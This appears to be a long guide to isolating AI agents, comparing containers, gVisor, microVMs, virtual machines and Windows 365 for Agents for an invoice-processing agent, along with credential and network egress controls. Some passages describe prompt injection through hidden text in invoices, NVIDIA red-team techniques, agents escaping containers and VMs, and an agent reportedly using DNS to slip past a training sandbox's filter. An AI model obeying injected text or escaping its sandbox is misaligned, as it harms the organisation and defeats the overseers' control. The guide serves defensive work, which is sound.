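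Containers typically start in about a second or less and slow most work only slightly. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured how fast two programs could send each other data on a small development board. With the programs in separate containers, the speed was within 13% of the speed without containers.

On a Mac, products such as Docker Desktop run Linux containers inside a virtual machine. An agent that escapes its container can reach the virtual machine, its other containers and any Mac folders the user has shared with the virtual machine, but not the Mac's own kernel.

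### A user-space kernel: gVisor

gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between a container and the host's kernel. When the PDF reader asks for the invoice, gVisor intercepts the system call and looks up the file itself. It then fetches the contents from the host through a much smaller set of system calls than an ordinary container can make. The shared drive is not among the folders it serves, so the request for the payroll spreadsheet fails.

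gVisor still runs on the host's kernel, but the agent cannot call most of that kernel directly. To escape, an attacker would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel. An attacker could realistically find the first, because researchers have already found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code, according to Abdollahi and colleagues.

The extra step makes system calls slower. In 2019 Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening files took up to 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since changed how it handles files, so these figures are a better guide to which operations are slower than to how much slower they are now. An invoice agent opens few files per invoice and would hardly be affected, but a coding agent that installs packages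 containing thousands of small files might slow down noticeably.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down so that it starts quickly and uses little memory. Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker and uses it to run customers' code on several of its cloud services. Kata Containers puts containers inside small virtual machines so that administrators can keep using their container tools.

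The PDF reader's request now goes to the microVM's own kernel, which finds the invoice on a virtual disk. If the kernel needs data from that disk, it requests it from the virtual machine monitor, the host program that simulates the machine's hardware. The monitor reads the data from a single file on the host that holds the entire virtual disk. The payroll spreadsheet isn't in that file, and the microVM's kernel can't request anything outside it.

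A flaw in the microVM's kernel would give an attacker control of only the microVM. To reach the host, the attacker would need a second flaw, this one in the monitor or the virtualisation hardware. The monitor simulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

A shared folder weakens this protection. Many sandboxes let the user share a folder from the host to avoid copying files in and out. The agent can then read, change or delete anything in that folder without exploiting a flaw.

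In 2020 Alexandru Agache and other Amazon engineers who developed Firecracker reported that a microVM could begin running an application in under 125 milliseconds. Its memory overhead was about 3 MB, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor. The engineers tested Firecracker on a large server with a minimal Linux system. These figures exclude the application's own memory use and loading time, and a full browser would add seconds to the start.

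### Full virtual machines and separate computers

In a full virtual machine, the request takes the same route as in a microVM, but the monitor simulates a whole computer, with a display, a keyboard and sometimes sound and USB. Each simulated device adds host code that processes data from the agent and could contain a flaw. In return, the machine can run Windows or another desktop system, which many office applications require.

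A full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start, according to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025), which gives this as a general observation, not a measurement. A virtual machine running a desktop system also needs several gigabytes of memory. Once started, it runs ordinary computation at close to full speed.

An agent on a separate computer uses that computer's kernel and disk. The computer shares no kernel, memory or virtual machine monitor with the clerk's laptop, so a flaw in those components can't connect the two. They can still be connected through anything they share, such as the office network, user accounts and the software that IT uses to manage both. The organisation pays for the hardware, and wiping and reinstalling a computer can take an hour or more. In Prasakis's survey of people who use AI coding agents, 2 of the 26 who currently used a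 sandbox gave the agent a separate machine.

Even when the sandbox works as intended, an agent can reach everything its folders and accounts give it access to. The choice of technology determines how hard it is to get further, so a virtual machine or separate hardware doesn't help much if the agent signs in as the clerk and connects to the shared drive.

### How much isolation an agent needs

The National Cyber Security Centre has published a four-level model of compute isolation. According to Turner, an agent at the lowest level runs alongside other workloads with no isolation, and an agent at the highest level runs on dedicated hardware. The invoice agent's virtual machine falls between these two levels.

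For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach. An agent that visits 25 supplier portals needs network access, so its safety also depends on egress control, the rules on which outside network addresses it may contact.

A virtual machine is no better than a container at preventing an agent from making wrong entries in forms it is allowed to fill in. If an office can either improve isolation or give the agent an account with fewer permissions, but not both, it should therefore restrict the account.

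But agents do sometimes look for ways out of a sandbox, and according to Abdollahi and colleagues, they have escaped from both containers and virtual machines by exploiting misconfigurations and software flaws. An attacker can also take control of an agent, and NVIDIA recommends virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. A separate kernel is also useful for the invoice agent because its browser runs code from 25 outside websites, and a malicious page could attack the browser without involving the model. For an organisation that already runs virtual machines, adding one is an inexpensive way to protect against these risks.

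The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation, since an agent might find a flaw in any one of them. A common arrangement is to run the agent in a process sandbox, inside a container, inside a virtual machine. The layers should not all depend on the same kernel, because one flaw in it could defeat them all.

### Disposable environments and snapshots

An environment that an agent uses every day accumulates material such as downloaded invoices, session tokens and possibly a malicious program. NVIDIA recommends rules on how long a sandbox lasts, to keep code, intellectual property and secrets from building up. Podala Narasimha advises a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users lets material from one session affect the next.

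A disposable environment solves this by starting from a clean template and deleting everything when the job ends. If a hostile invoice changes the agent's saved instructions, the change disappears with the environment. Stolen tokens and new OAuth grants still outlast the environment, as in Microsoft's OpenClaw example. The template also needs maintenance, since any flaw in it reappears in every copy.

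A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's disk, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. Administrators can start new environments from it with the browser already installed or even running. A snapshot that includes memory may contain passwords or tokens, so administrators should take it before the agent signs in to anything.

Snapshots also let an agent undo mistakes. Yan built a prototype that runs an agent's safe commands immediately and blocks forbidden ones. Before running an uncertain command, it copies the agent's working folder, and it restores the copy if the command fails. In 80 attempts, it blocked all 20 destructive commands, reversed all 20 failures and let the other 40 commands run normally.

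The test used a 250 MB project folder. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan describes this overhead as 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is 39% of 4.69. Most of the delay came from copying the whole folder, so a file system that records only the changes would probably be faster.

The prototype restores the copy only when a command reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong files without an error, the prototype discards the copy. Yan acknowledges that the prototype also can't undo anything outside the sandbox, such as an email or a change to an online system. If the invoice agent saved a duplicate draft, restoring its virtual machine would leave the duplicate in the accounting system.

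### Pre-warmed pools and the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

A pre-warmed pool is a set of environments that are already running when a job arrives. The agent takes one, and the system starts a replacement in the background. Each environment still takes as long to start, but the agent doesn't wait for it. The drawback is the memory that idle environments use. The system should add credentials only once an environment has a job, because idle environments that hold credentials are worth attacking.

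Kubernetes is widely used software for running containers across a group of computers. One of its developer groups maintains Agent Sandbox, an extension that provides isolated environments where agents can run generated code. Administrators write a template that defines the permitted configuration, and an agent platform requests a matching environment by submitting a claim. The extension can fill the claim from a pool of environments started in advance. Administrators choose the isolation technology, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, through a configuration setting.

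Podala Narasimha's example for Agent Sandbox uses gVisor and gives the sandbox no Kubernetes credentials. The agent that plans the work can run elsewhere and use the sandbox only to run code. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of speed or resistance to attack. The example relies on an alpha version of the extension, so its settings may change.

Agent Sandbox suits an organisation that already runs Kubernetes and expects hundreds of short sessions. A finance office with one agent would have to learn a complicated system to get what an ordinary virtual machine with scheduled rebuilds provides.

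### Start-up time per invoice and per command

The approval record has no schedule for rebuilding the invoice agent's virtual machine. The most cautious choice is a fresh environment for each of the 300 invoices a week. If each environment takes 60 seconds to start, this adds 5 hours to the week's 30 hours of running time, or 17% to each 6-minute task. If each one takes 0.15 seconds, roughly what a microVM needs before the browser loads, the total is 45 seconds a week.

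The agent can work overnight, so the extra 5 hours add some electricity or cloud fees but take none of the clerk's time. Keeping one spare environment ready would remove the wait, because a replacement takes 60 seconds to start and the agent needs one only every 6 minutes. Alternatively, the office could use a fresh environment for each portal. If the agent visits every portal once a week, start-up would take 25 minutes a week, and a hostile file from one supplier could still affect only that supplier's invoices. The agent would also not have to sign in to the same portal repeatedly.

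Some agents start a sandbox for every command instead of every job. Shuru, one of the products that Prasakis examined, is intended for this use. The agent runs on the host and sends its commands into a microVM. A coding agent that works 30 hours a week and runs a command every 30 seconds would start 3,600 sandboxes a week.

| Start-up time | Fresh environment per invoice (300 a week) | Fresh environment per command (3,600 a week) |
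|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5 hours | 60 hours |
| 1 second | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 0.15 seconds | 45 seconds | 9 minutes |

If each start took 60 seconds, the coding agent would spend twice as long waiting as working. A pool of pre-started machines would reduce the wait, but two replacements would have to be starting at any given moment to keep up. Fast-starting microVMs and process sandboxes therefore matter most for agents that isolate each command. For the invoice agent, a slow but familiar virtual machine is good enough.

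Isolating each command separately does not suit every agent, even when it is fast. A coding agent can save its files in a shared folder between commands, but a browser agent depends on the page that its last click opened, so it has to keep the same browser until its task is finished.

### SideKernel, a microVM for coding agents on a Mac

Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, released the SideKernel paper in October 2026. He asked developers why they do not use sandboxes and built one based on their answers.

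In a survey of 80 people, 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were having to set everything up from scratch and getting network connections to work, each mentioned by 8 people. Only 4 complained that the sandbox was slow.

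Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and a third of the agent users worked in cyber security. He therefore expects the real rate to be lower than 38.2%. It could also be higher, because 7 of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their agent was sufficient, so some of them may already have been using a process sandbox.

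SideKernel starts a microVM when the user types a command and shares the current folder with it. Claude Code, the only agent it supports, runs inside. A small program on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to the agent's requests, so the credentials stay out of the agent's reach except during a first sign-in inside the sandbox. Users can save a customised environment, and they can give the agent a file from outside the shared folder by approving a prompt.

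Prasakis tested SideKernel and four other microVM products on 23 features related to the survey's complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each had 12. SideKernel had 8 of the 9 file-sharing features and Docker had 6. Docker had all 5 networking features and SideKernel had 3.

These scores measure convenience, not how well any product resists an attack. Prasakis designed both the tests and one of the products, but he reduced the scope for bias by fixing the pass criteria in advance and counting only documented built-in features. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, and the paper gives no figures for speed or memory.

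Some of its convenient features also weaken the isolation. The agent can alter or destroy anything in the shared folder, and SideKernel automatically connects services that the agent starts to the user's Mac, which could expose the Mac to a malicious service. Prasakis lists both as accepted risks. For an IT department, the lack of activity logs and central settings, both of which Docker Sandboxes provides, is a bigger obstacle. His survey is still useful to a department that plans to require sandboxes, since it suggests that preparing the environment for staff would help more than a faster startup.

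### Airlock, which separates the agent from its supervisor

A sandbox needs a program that applies its rules and keeps its logs, which Abdollahi and colleagues call the supervisor. If the supervisor runs on the host, an agent that escapes to the host can change the rules and erase the logs. If it runs inside the agent's own virtual machine, the agent can do both without escaping. Airlock, published in November 2026 by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the supervisor in a second virtual machine.

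The agent and its supervisor run in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor keeps each machine's memory private from the other and from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own. When a PDF reader in the agent's machine requests an invoice, the agent's kernel places the request in a small area of memory that the two machines share. The supervisor's machine checks the request against the file rules, then either returns the contents or refuses, and records the decision. Network requests follow the same route. The agent holds only fake passwords and keys, which the supervisor replaces with real ones when it sends a request to an approved address.

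An attacker who took over the agent's entire machine, including its kernel, would still face the same rules. Airlock also copies its log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. If an attacker later took over the supervisor's machine, the earlier entries would survive, except those from the last few seconds.

The researchers ran OpenClaw on 12 benchmark tasks, six times each, with a model accessed over the internet. They compared Airlock with a version in which the agent and supervisor shared one confidential virtual machine. Each version had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory in total.

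| Measurement | One shared machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (+7%) |
| Part of that time spent on local processing | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (+33%) |
| Average time per task with the outside log | Not measured | 95.0 seconds |

The time per task rose much less than the local processing time because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. In separate tests, bulk data transfer speed between the agent and the supervisor fell by 51–70%. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. If the 7% applied to the invoice agent, it would add about 2 hours a week.

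No processor with the required Arm feature was on sale when the researchers did this work, so they emulated the feature on a development board. They call the results a best-effort approximation and expect real hardware to be faster. The baseline was also a confidential virtual machine, so the 7% is the overhead of adding the second machine and doesn't include the overhead of moving from an ordinary laptop. The security claims rest on an analysis of the design, and the paper reports no attempt to break it.

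Like other sandboxes, Airlock cannot detect errors in a draft invoice. It is still a research prototype, and its main lesson for an IT department is to keep the rules and logs on a different machine from the agent. An office can do much of this with ordinary virtual machines, but would then have to trust the host.

### Which option suits which risk

The table uses the risk ratings from the approval process and assumes that the agent has its own narrow accounts.

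| Option | Suits | Choose another option if |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Low risk: a coding agent that works on one folder with a backup, using settings that IT has checked | The agent runs unfamiliar programs, or the user's account has access to valuable data |
| Container | Low risk: summaries of public web pages | The host also runs other departments' work |
| gVisor | Low risk, but with generated code: many short jobs on an existing container platform | The work involves opening thousands of small files |
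| MicroVM | Moderate risk: generated code, or a fresh environment for every command | The agent needs Windows or a full desktop |
| Full virtual machine | Moderate risk: browser and desktop agents, including the invoice agent. High risk if IT rebuilds it before each job | An escape to the host would expose data that the organisation cannot afford to lose |
| Separate computer | High risk: sensitive records, or tests of software that may be hostile | The machine would need the same accounts and shared drives as staff, which would defeat the purpose |

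## Giving browser and desktop agents a computer of their own

A virtual machine keeps the invoice agent away from the clerk's files, but the agent still has to sign in to 25 supplier portals and the accounting system. A coding agent can often work on a copy of a project folder, which a developer can discard if the agent ruins it. The invoice agent can't work on a copy of a supplier's portal, so it has to use the live site with a working account, which an attacker would also want.

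Suppose the IT department sets up the virtual machine correctly, and the clerk then signs in to her email inside it because one supplier sends invoices as attachments. Hidden text in an invoice leads the model to request a search of the mailbox for passwords. The mail service accepts her session cookie (the sign-in token in the browser) and returns the messages. The virtual machine doesn't prevent this because the messages are on the mail service's computers, and the agent can read them without escaping the virtual machine.

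Single sign-on, which lets one login open many applications, makes this worse. On the virtual desktops that Microsoft rents out for agents, signing in to Windows also gives access to the work applications linked to that account. An agent signed in to Windows as the clerk could reach her mailbox even if nobody had opened it there. Because of single sign-on, Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool for computer use runs (preview)* tells customers to secure the machines and restrict which sites the agent can visit.

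### Four places to run the agent

The quickest option to set up is an agent that runs in the clerk's own browser, as an add-on or a built-in feature. It can reach every site where she is signed in and do almost anything she can do in a browser. The cookies stay on her laptop. The portals' logs record the agent's clicks under her name, so IT can't tell them from hers unless the agent keeps its own log. The invoice job would either occupy her browser for six hours of every working day or require leaving her laptop unlocked and running overnight.

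A browser profile is a separate store of cookies, saved passwords and add-ons within the same browser. If the clerk creates a profile for the agent and signs in there only to the portals and a draft-only accounting account, a hostile page can't use her mailbox, because that profile has no cookie for it. IT should test this on a company laptop, since Windows may sign a new profile in to work applications automatically. The separation holds only inside the browser. Both profiles' cookies are in folders that belong to the clerk's account, so an agent that can read files or run programs may be able to read both.

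With a supplier-hosted browser, the agent works on the supplier's computers and the employee watches through a web page. The agent can't reach her files, her other tabs or the office network. The supplier holds the cookies for every site she signs in to there, so the supplier review has to cover how long it keeps them. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a hosted browser. According to Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs*, this browser is outside the customer's identity system and device policies and cannot use internal resources or custom desktop programs. If the accounting system ran only on the office network, the agent could collect the invoices but not enter them. Microsoft does not recommend the hosted browser for production.

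An agent on a virtual desktop run by the organisation can reach whatever the desktop's account and network settings allow, including desktop programs. Cookies stay on the desktop until IT resets it. IT can manage the desktop like a staff laptop and, if it has given the agent a separate name, see the agent's sign-ins under that name.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Where the session cookies are | What IT can see | What becomes impossible |
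|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's signed-in browser | Every site where she is signed in | Her laptop, in her own profile | Her name in every log | Very little |
| Separate browser profile | Sites signed in under that profile; possibly more if the agent can read files | Her laptop, in another folder | The same laptop; a separate name only where the agent has its own login | Work that also needs her email or other accounts |
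| Supplier-hosted browser | Public sites, and accounts signed in there | The supplier's computers | Whatever records the supplier provides | Internal systems and custom desktop programs |
| Organisation's virtual desktop | Whatever its account and network settings allow | The virtual desktop, until a reset | Sign-ins, device status and security alerts | Work that depends on the employee's open tabs, or on sign-ins that survive a reset |

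The invoice agent's approval record requires a dedicated virtual machine and accounts with limited access, and only the organisation's virtual desktop meets these conditions. An office with no IT staff could come close by using a separate profile on a spare computer that contains nothing else.

### Windows 365 for Agents, from pool to reset

Windows 365 for Agents is a Microsoft service that supplies Windows desktops, called Cloud PCs, for AI agents to use. They run in Microsoft's data centres, but the customer manages them with Microsoft's Entra, which handles accounts and sign-in, and Intune, which applies settings to devices. An agent borrows a Cloud PC from a shared pool, and Microsoft says the service resets it after use, whereas an employee's Cloud PC keeps her files from one day to the next.

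An administrator first creates the pool in Intune, specifying a billing plan, a region, the number of desktops (from 1 to 200), a disk image and the agents that may use the pool. Microsoft says building the desktops takes 20–30 minutes. The finance office needs only one desktop, and could use a custom image that already contains the approved PDF reader. Some later changes to the pool don't reach existing desktops until an administrator rebuilds them, so IT should check that security fixes have reached them.

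When an agent has work to do, its application checks out a desktop. The service reserves one and returns a session number and two web addresses, one for controlling the desktop and one for viewing it. Checkout can take up to 30 seconds, according to Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*. The application can attach an identifier to its request so that repeating it after a network fault doesn't reserve a second desktop.

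The agent then operates the desktop through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The tools let it click, type, take screenshots, control the browser and run commands. An invoice job doesn't need the ability to run commands, although Microsoft says the service limits them to an allowlist.

At the end of a session, the application checks the desktop in, and the service closes the connections, resets the machine and returns it to the pool. If the application doesn't check it in, the service ends the session after 30 minutes without activity. Sessions have no maximum length, and any request to the desktop restarts the 30 minutes. An agent could therefore keep one desktop for days without a reset, with every cookie and downloaded file still on it.

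Checking out a fresh desktop for each portal leaves the agent signed in to two accounts at a time instead of 26, and adds at most 12.5 minutes of waiting a week.

Microsoft advises customers to save an agent's progress outside the desktop, because an interrupted session loses everything on it. If the agent saved a draft invoice just before the interruption but had not recorded doing so, the replacement session would enter the same invoice again. The replacement session should therefore search the accounting system for the invoice number before creating a draft.

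### Whose account the agent uses

The service can give each agent its own Entra account. An administrator decides what that account may open, and Microsoft says agents never reuse or impersonate employees' credentials. Administrators can also set sign-in rules for the agent and, since June 2026, block it when its desktop doesn't comply with the organisation's security settings, according to Microsoft (2026).

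By default, sessions in the programming interface run under a human user's account. A session under a separate agent identity requires an additional token, and Microsoft asks customers to get in touch to set it up.

Copilot Studio agents can use the same Cloud PCs, and by default they use the credentials of the person who built them. Microsoft warns that anyone who uses a shared agent with this setting can act with the builder's access on the machine. If the head of accounts payable built the invoice agent and shared it with a temporary worker, the worker would gain her access to that desktop and, through single sign-on, possibly to her other applications. IT can check which account an agent uses by running a test invoice and reading the name in the sign-in log.

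The records of agent activity also differ. Microsoft describes a trail that starts with the employee's prompt and links it to the agent's sign-ins, security alerts and data access. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* states that screenshots and messages go into a history that only the agent's owner can open. That slide deck dates from the preview, so the rule may have changed, and a security team should confirm before an incident that it can read this history.

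Even a complete audit trail is useful only if someone knows what the agent should have been doing. Gidi Cohen, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026), worries less about clever attacks on the model than about agents misusing data in systems the company doesn't fully understand.

### When a person signs in for the agent

The supplier portals are a harder problem than Microsoft's own applications. Microsoft explains that Entra ties its tokens to one desktop, so a thief can't use them from another machine. Each of the 25 suppliers issues its own cookies, with whatever protection it built. Some also send a code to the clerk's phone, which the agent doesn't have.

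Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent stop at the sign-in page and let the clerk log in. The clerk opens a live view of the desktop, takes over the mouse and keyboard, types the password and the code, and gives control back. The agent then continues with the cookie that the portal has placed in the browser.

The handover keeps the password out of the model's message list, as long as the software takes no screenshots while the clerk types. But the agent then has all the rights of the account until the cookie expires or the desktop resets. For example, if the clerk's portal login can change her company's delivery address, the agent can change it too. The approval record therefore specifies separate portal logins.

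The live view always gives control to the latest person who requests it, so one supervisor could interrupt another who is typing a password. The application can make the view read-only, which is the better setting for anyone who only needs to watch.

The more often a desktop is reset, the more often the clerk has to take over and sign in. If each sign-in takes a minute, she would spend 25 minutes a week signing in with one desktop per portal, and five hours with one per invoice. She would also have to be present, so the agent couldn't work through the portals overnight.

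Copilot Studio has another option for sites that need only a password. An administrator saves the username and password for each site, and the tool fills them in at sign-in. The passwords can be kept in Microsoft's storage or in the customer's own Azure Key Vault, a service for storing credentials. The office could use this for most portals and have the clerk sign in to the few that send codes.

A person could also watch the agent throughout. Microsoft lists financial transactions among the tasks that need a person present, yet the sample invoice instructions for Copilot Studio have the agent submit the form without confirmation. If someone watched all 30 hours of the agent's work, the office would save only 10 of the clerk's 40 hours. Microsoft's mixed pattern fits the job better. The agent works alone up to a checkpoint, in this case the saved draft, where a person reviews the result.

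### Current status, and an alternative from Amazon

Microsoft announced that Windows 365 for Agents became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026. MustaphaLazrek (2026), in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*, announced the release of Copilot Studio's screen-operating tool on 13 May. But in June Microsoft's documentation still marked both the hosted browser and the Cloud PC pools in Copilot Studio as previews, which Microsoft says aren't meant for production. The route through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, was not marked as a preview. An office that wants to use Copilot Studio without a preview feature can register its own Windows machine, such as the virtual machine in the approval record. That machine handles one job at a time, which is enough for 30 hours a week.

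Amazon Web Services released a narrower product, AgentCore Browser, in October 2025. It gives an agent a browser in Amazon's cloud instead of a Windows desktop and runs each session in a separate microVM. A person can watch and take control, and the customer can keep recordings in its own storage. At release, sessions ended after 15 minutes by default and could last 8 hours at most, so the invoice job would need at least four sessions a week. That cap is a useful safeguard that Microsoft's service lacks.

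AgentCore Browser suits organisations with developers, because somebody has to write or adapt the software that controls it. It can't run a desktop accounting program. For the finance office, the choice depends mainly on whether the accounting system works in a browser and which company already manages the office's accounts.

### Rules about which sites an agent may use

Most business versions of browser agents give administrators some control over which sites the agent may use. These rules differ from a network allowlist because the agent's own software or the browser applies them. A rule may cover only some of the agent's actions, which include opening a page, reading it, and clicking or typing on it.

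By default, Copilot Studio agents can work on any website or application. An administrator can list the permitted ones, but Microsoft says an agent can still open unlisted sites, though it can't act on them. Text on an unlisted page can therefore reach the model. Opening a page can also disclose information, since its web address may contain data such as an invoice number. Microsoft recommends also restricting the browser on the agent's machine, for example through Intune.

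A site list is also too coarse to enforce the invoice agent's limits. Each entry in Copilot Studio covers every page on a website. The accounting system has to be on the list, so the agent can open the supplier-records page as well as the invoice form unless the account's permissions block it.

The list will probably grow beyond 26 entries because portals often use other addresses for signing in or downloading files. IT should be wary of adding a general file-hosting service because an attacker could also publish a page there.

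Other suppliers set their limits differently:

- Anthropic opened its Claude extension for Chrome to business customers in late 2025. Their administrators can switch it off for the whole organisation or list allowed and blocked sites.
- Google's management policies for Chrome let administrators turn off Gemini's ability to act on web pages, or restrict it by address. In December 2025 Google also described a built-in limit that confines the agent to sites related to its task.
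- OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 with fixed limits on the agent. It could not download files, and on certain financial sites it paused unless the user was watching. The invoice job would have stalled at the first PDF.
- Perplexity offers businesses a centrally managed version of its Comet browser.

Suppliers change these settings often, so IT should test the version it is about to deploy. An administrator can put a harmless page on an unlisted site and ask the agent to open it, repeat a word from it and press a button. If the agent can repeat the word, the rule doesn't keep hostile text away from the model.

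### How well the built-in defences hold

Suppliers also train their models to ignore injected instructions and add filters that look for them. In August 2025 Anthropic tested its browser agent, a Chrome extension, on 123 hostile cases. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without its new defences and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model with stronger defences, against an automated attacker that could make many attempts.

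That is a large improvement in three months, and later models may do better. But Anthropic was testing its own product, the two tests used different methods, and the company wrote that a 1% rate remained a meaningful risk. An office also can't use the figure to calculate incidents per week, because it doesn't know how many of its 300 invoices contain an attack.

The measurements are a good reason to prefer a recent model, but they don't justify giving it a more powerful account.

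### What 30 agent-hours a week cost

A Cloud PC for agents costs $0.40 an hour in the United States and $0.52 in Europe and the United Kingdom, according to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents*. Using one for 30 hours a week therefore costs $12 a week at the lower rate and $15.60 at the higher.

The schedule can change the bill because Microsoft adds up the time that agents work within each clock hour and rounds it up to a full hour. Running an agent six hours a night for five nights, starting on the hour, costs $12. If the agent instead handled a few invoices in every hour of the week, the office would pay for 168 hours, or $67.20. Processing the invoices in batches is cheaper and needs only one desktop.

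Through Agent 365, the office would also pay $5 a month for a desktop that is always ready. Rework, a business site, reports that the Agent 365 licence costs $15 per user a month and that customers also need Intune and Azure subscriptions. With one licence, the total is about $72 a month, or $16.60 a week, before any charge for the AI model.

The agent's own fees can be much larger than the cost of its computer. During the preview, Copilot Studio charged five credits for each step an agent took, and Microsoft prices a credit at $0.01. At a dozen steps per invoice, each invoice costs $0.60, and 300 invoices a week cost $180. Microsoft counts several clicks as one step in some cases, so six steps per invoice, or $90 a week, is also plausible. A trial would show the actual cost. The first 50 hours on a Cloud PC are free, and the 300 past invoices in the approval trial would use 30 of them.

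The table shows the cost of the computer alone, at US rates. The spare laptop figure assumes a $600 machine that lasts three years. The Amazon figure assumes one processor and 4 GB of memory in constant use, at the prices Amazon published in 2025.

| Arrangement | Cost of the computer per week | How it suits the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's signed-in browser | Nothing extra | The agent would have her mailbox and payment rights |
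| Separate profile on a spare laptop | About $4 | Workable for a small office, with separate portal logins and a draft-only accounting account |
| Supplier-hosted browser (Amazon) | About $4 | Works only if the accounting system is online; needs a developer |
| Organisation's virtual desktop (Windows 365 for Agents) | $12, or about $16.60 with the Agent 365 fees | Meets the approval record if IT gives the agent its own identity and resets the desktop between portals |

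## Limiting network access and protecting credentials

An IT department could run the invoice agent on a well-isolated virtual desktop but still give it open internet access and a password for the whole accounting system. Hidden text in a supplier's PDF might then lead the model to look up every supplier's bank details and paste them into a form on an attacker's website. This attack doesn't require escaping the virtual machine, because the agent can already read the data and send it over the internet. It could expose as much accounting data as it would if the agent ran on the clerk's laptop.

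The July incident at AISI involved no escape either, since AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for the tests.

In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, Heaton (2026) adds that even an agent with read-only access can leak data through the web addresses it opens. Opening a page can also trigger a confirmation or a password reset.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. Open outbound access let the team set up a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it directly. Where outbound access was tightly restricted, the team had to work through the agent itself, getting past its output filters and restarting sessions when it began refusing, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. The post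 gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

### Refusing by default and checking what gets through

IT controls egress by blocking all outgoing connections except those to an allowlist of destinations the job needs. NVIDIA recommends enforcing this with controls that the agent can't reach. These controls therefore belong outside the agent's virtual machine, preferably on a separate computer.

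A simple firewall allows or blocks traffic by IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network. Websites change their addresses often, so IT usually needs a proxy, which can allow sites by name. The proxy is a program that receives the agent's web requests and forwards the permitted ones. Nearly all websites now encrypt their traffic, so unless the proxy decrypts it, the proxy can identify the site but can't distinguish downloading an invoice from uploading a spreadsheet.

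The proxy has to decrypt a request to check its contents. IT installs a certificate on the agent's machine so that its browser accepts the proxy in place of the real site, and the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to that site. The proxy can then block uploads, large form submissions or particular pages. But passwords and bank details also pass through it in readable form, which makes it worth attacking. Some programs reject the substitute certificate and stop working.

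Turner reports that where an allowlist is too blunt, the NCSC suggests a proxy that holds unusual connections until a person approves them. NVIDIA favours a similar default for developers, combined with a company-wide list of forbidden sites that developers can't override. It also notes that a tight allowlist reduces approval prompts and the fatigue they cause. An invoice agent that works overnight has nobody to approve its unusual connections, so its proxy should refuse them.

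### Leaks through name lookups and internal addresses

Rules on web traffic can miss the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a site's name into an IP address. When a program looks up a name, the query normally travels to servers chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data as part of a made-up name under that domain, even if the agent never opens a web page. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a research agent in a training sandbox had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot, according to Ghosh's *Tracekit Box* (2026). The sandbox's network filter didn't cover DNS.

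NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers. That isn't enough if those servers forward every query they can't answer, so they should also refuse to look up names that aren't on the allowlist. Alternatively, the sandbox can leave all lookups to the proxy.

The owner of a permitted domain name can also point it to an internal address, such as a server on the office network or the metadata service, where a cloud machine can often obtain its own credentials. The owner can also switch addresses between the proxy's check and the connection. Ghosh avoids both problems by having the proxy look up the name once, refuse internal addresses, and connect only to the address it checked.

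### The NCSC's four levels of network restriction

The NCSC's August advice includes a four-level scale for network access, which Heaton sets out. The last column applies it to the finance office.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Could the invoice agent work this way? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Yes, but any website could receive the office's data |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Yes, with the portals, the accounting system and the model provider on the list |
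| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | Only if someone else downloaded the invoices and entered the results |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, with the model running inside it | As for level 3, and the office would also need hardware that can run a suitable model |

Heaton suggests asking suppliers which level their product runs at. Institutions also need to ask how many destinations the agent is allowed to reach, since level 2 covers both an agent with three and one with three thousand.

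The finance office could get closer to level 3 by splitting the job between two agents. One would collect PDFs from the portals and have no accounting login. The other would read the PDFs and enter the drafts, with access only to the accounting system and the model provider. Hidden text in a PDF could still cause a wrong entry, but the agent that read it would have no portal or outside website to send data to. The office would need to maintain another sandbox and a folder for passing files between the agents.

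### Where allowlists fail

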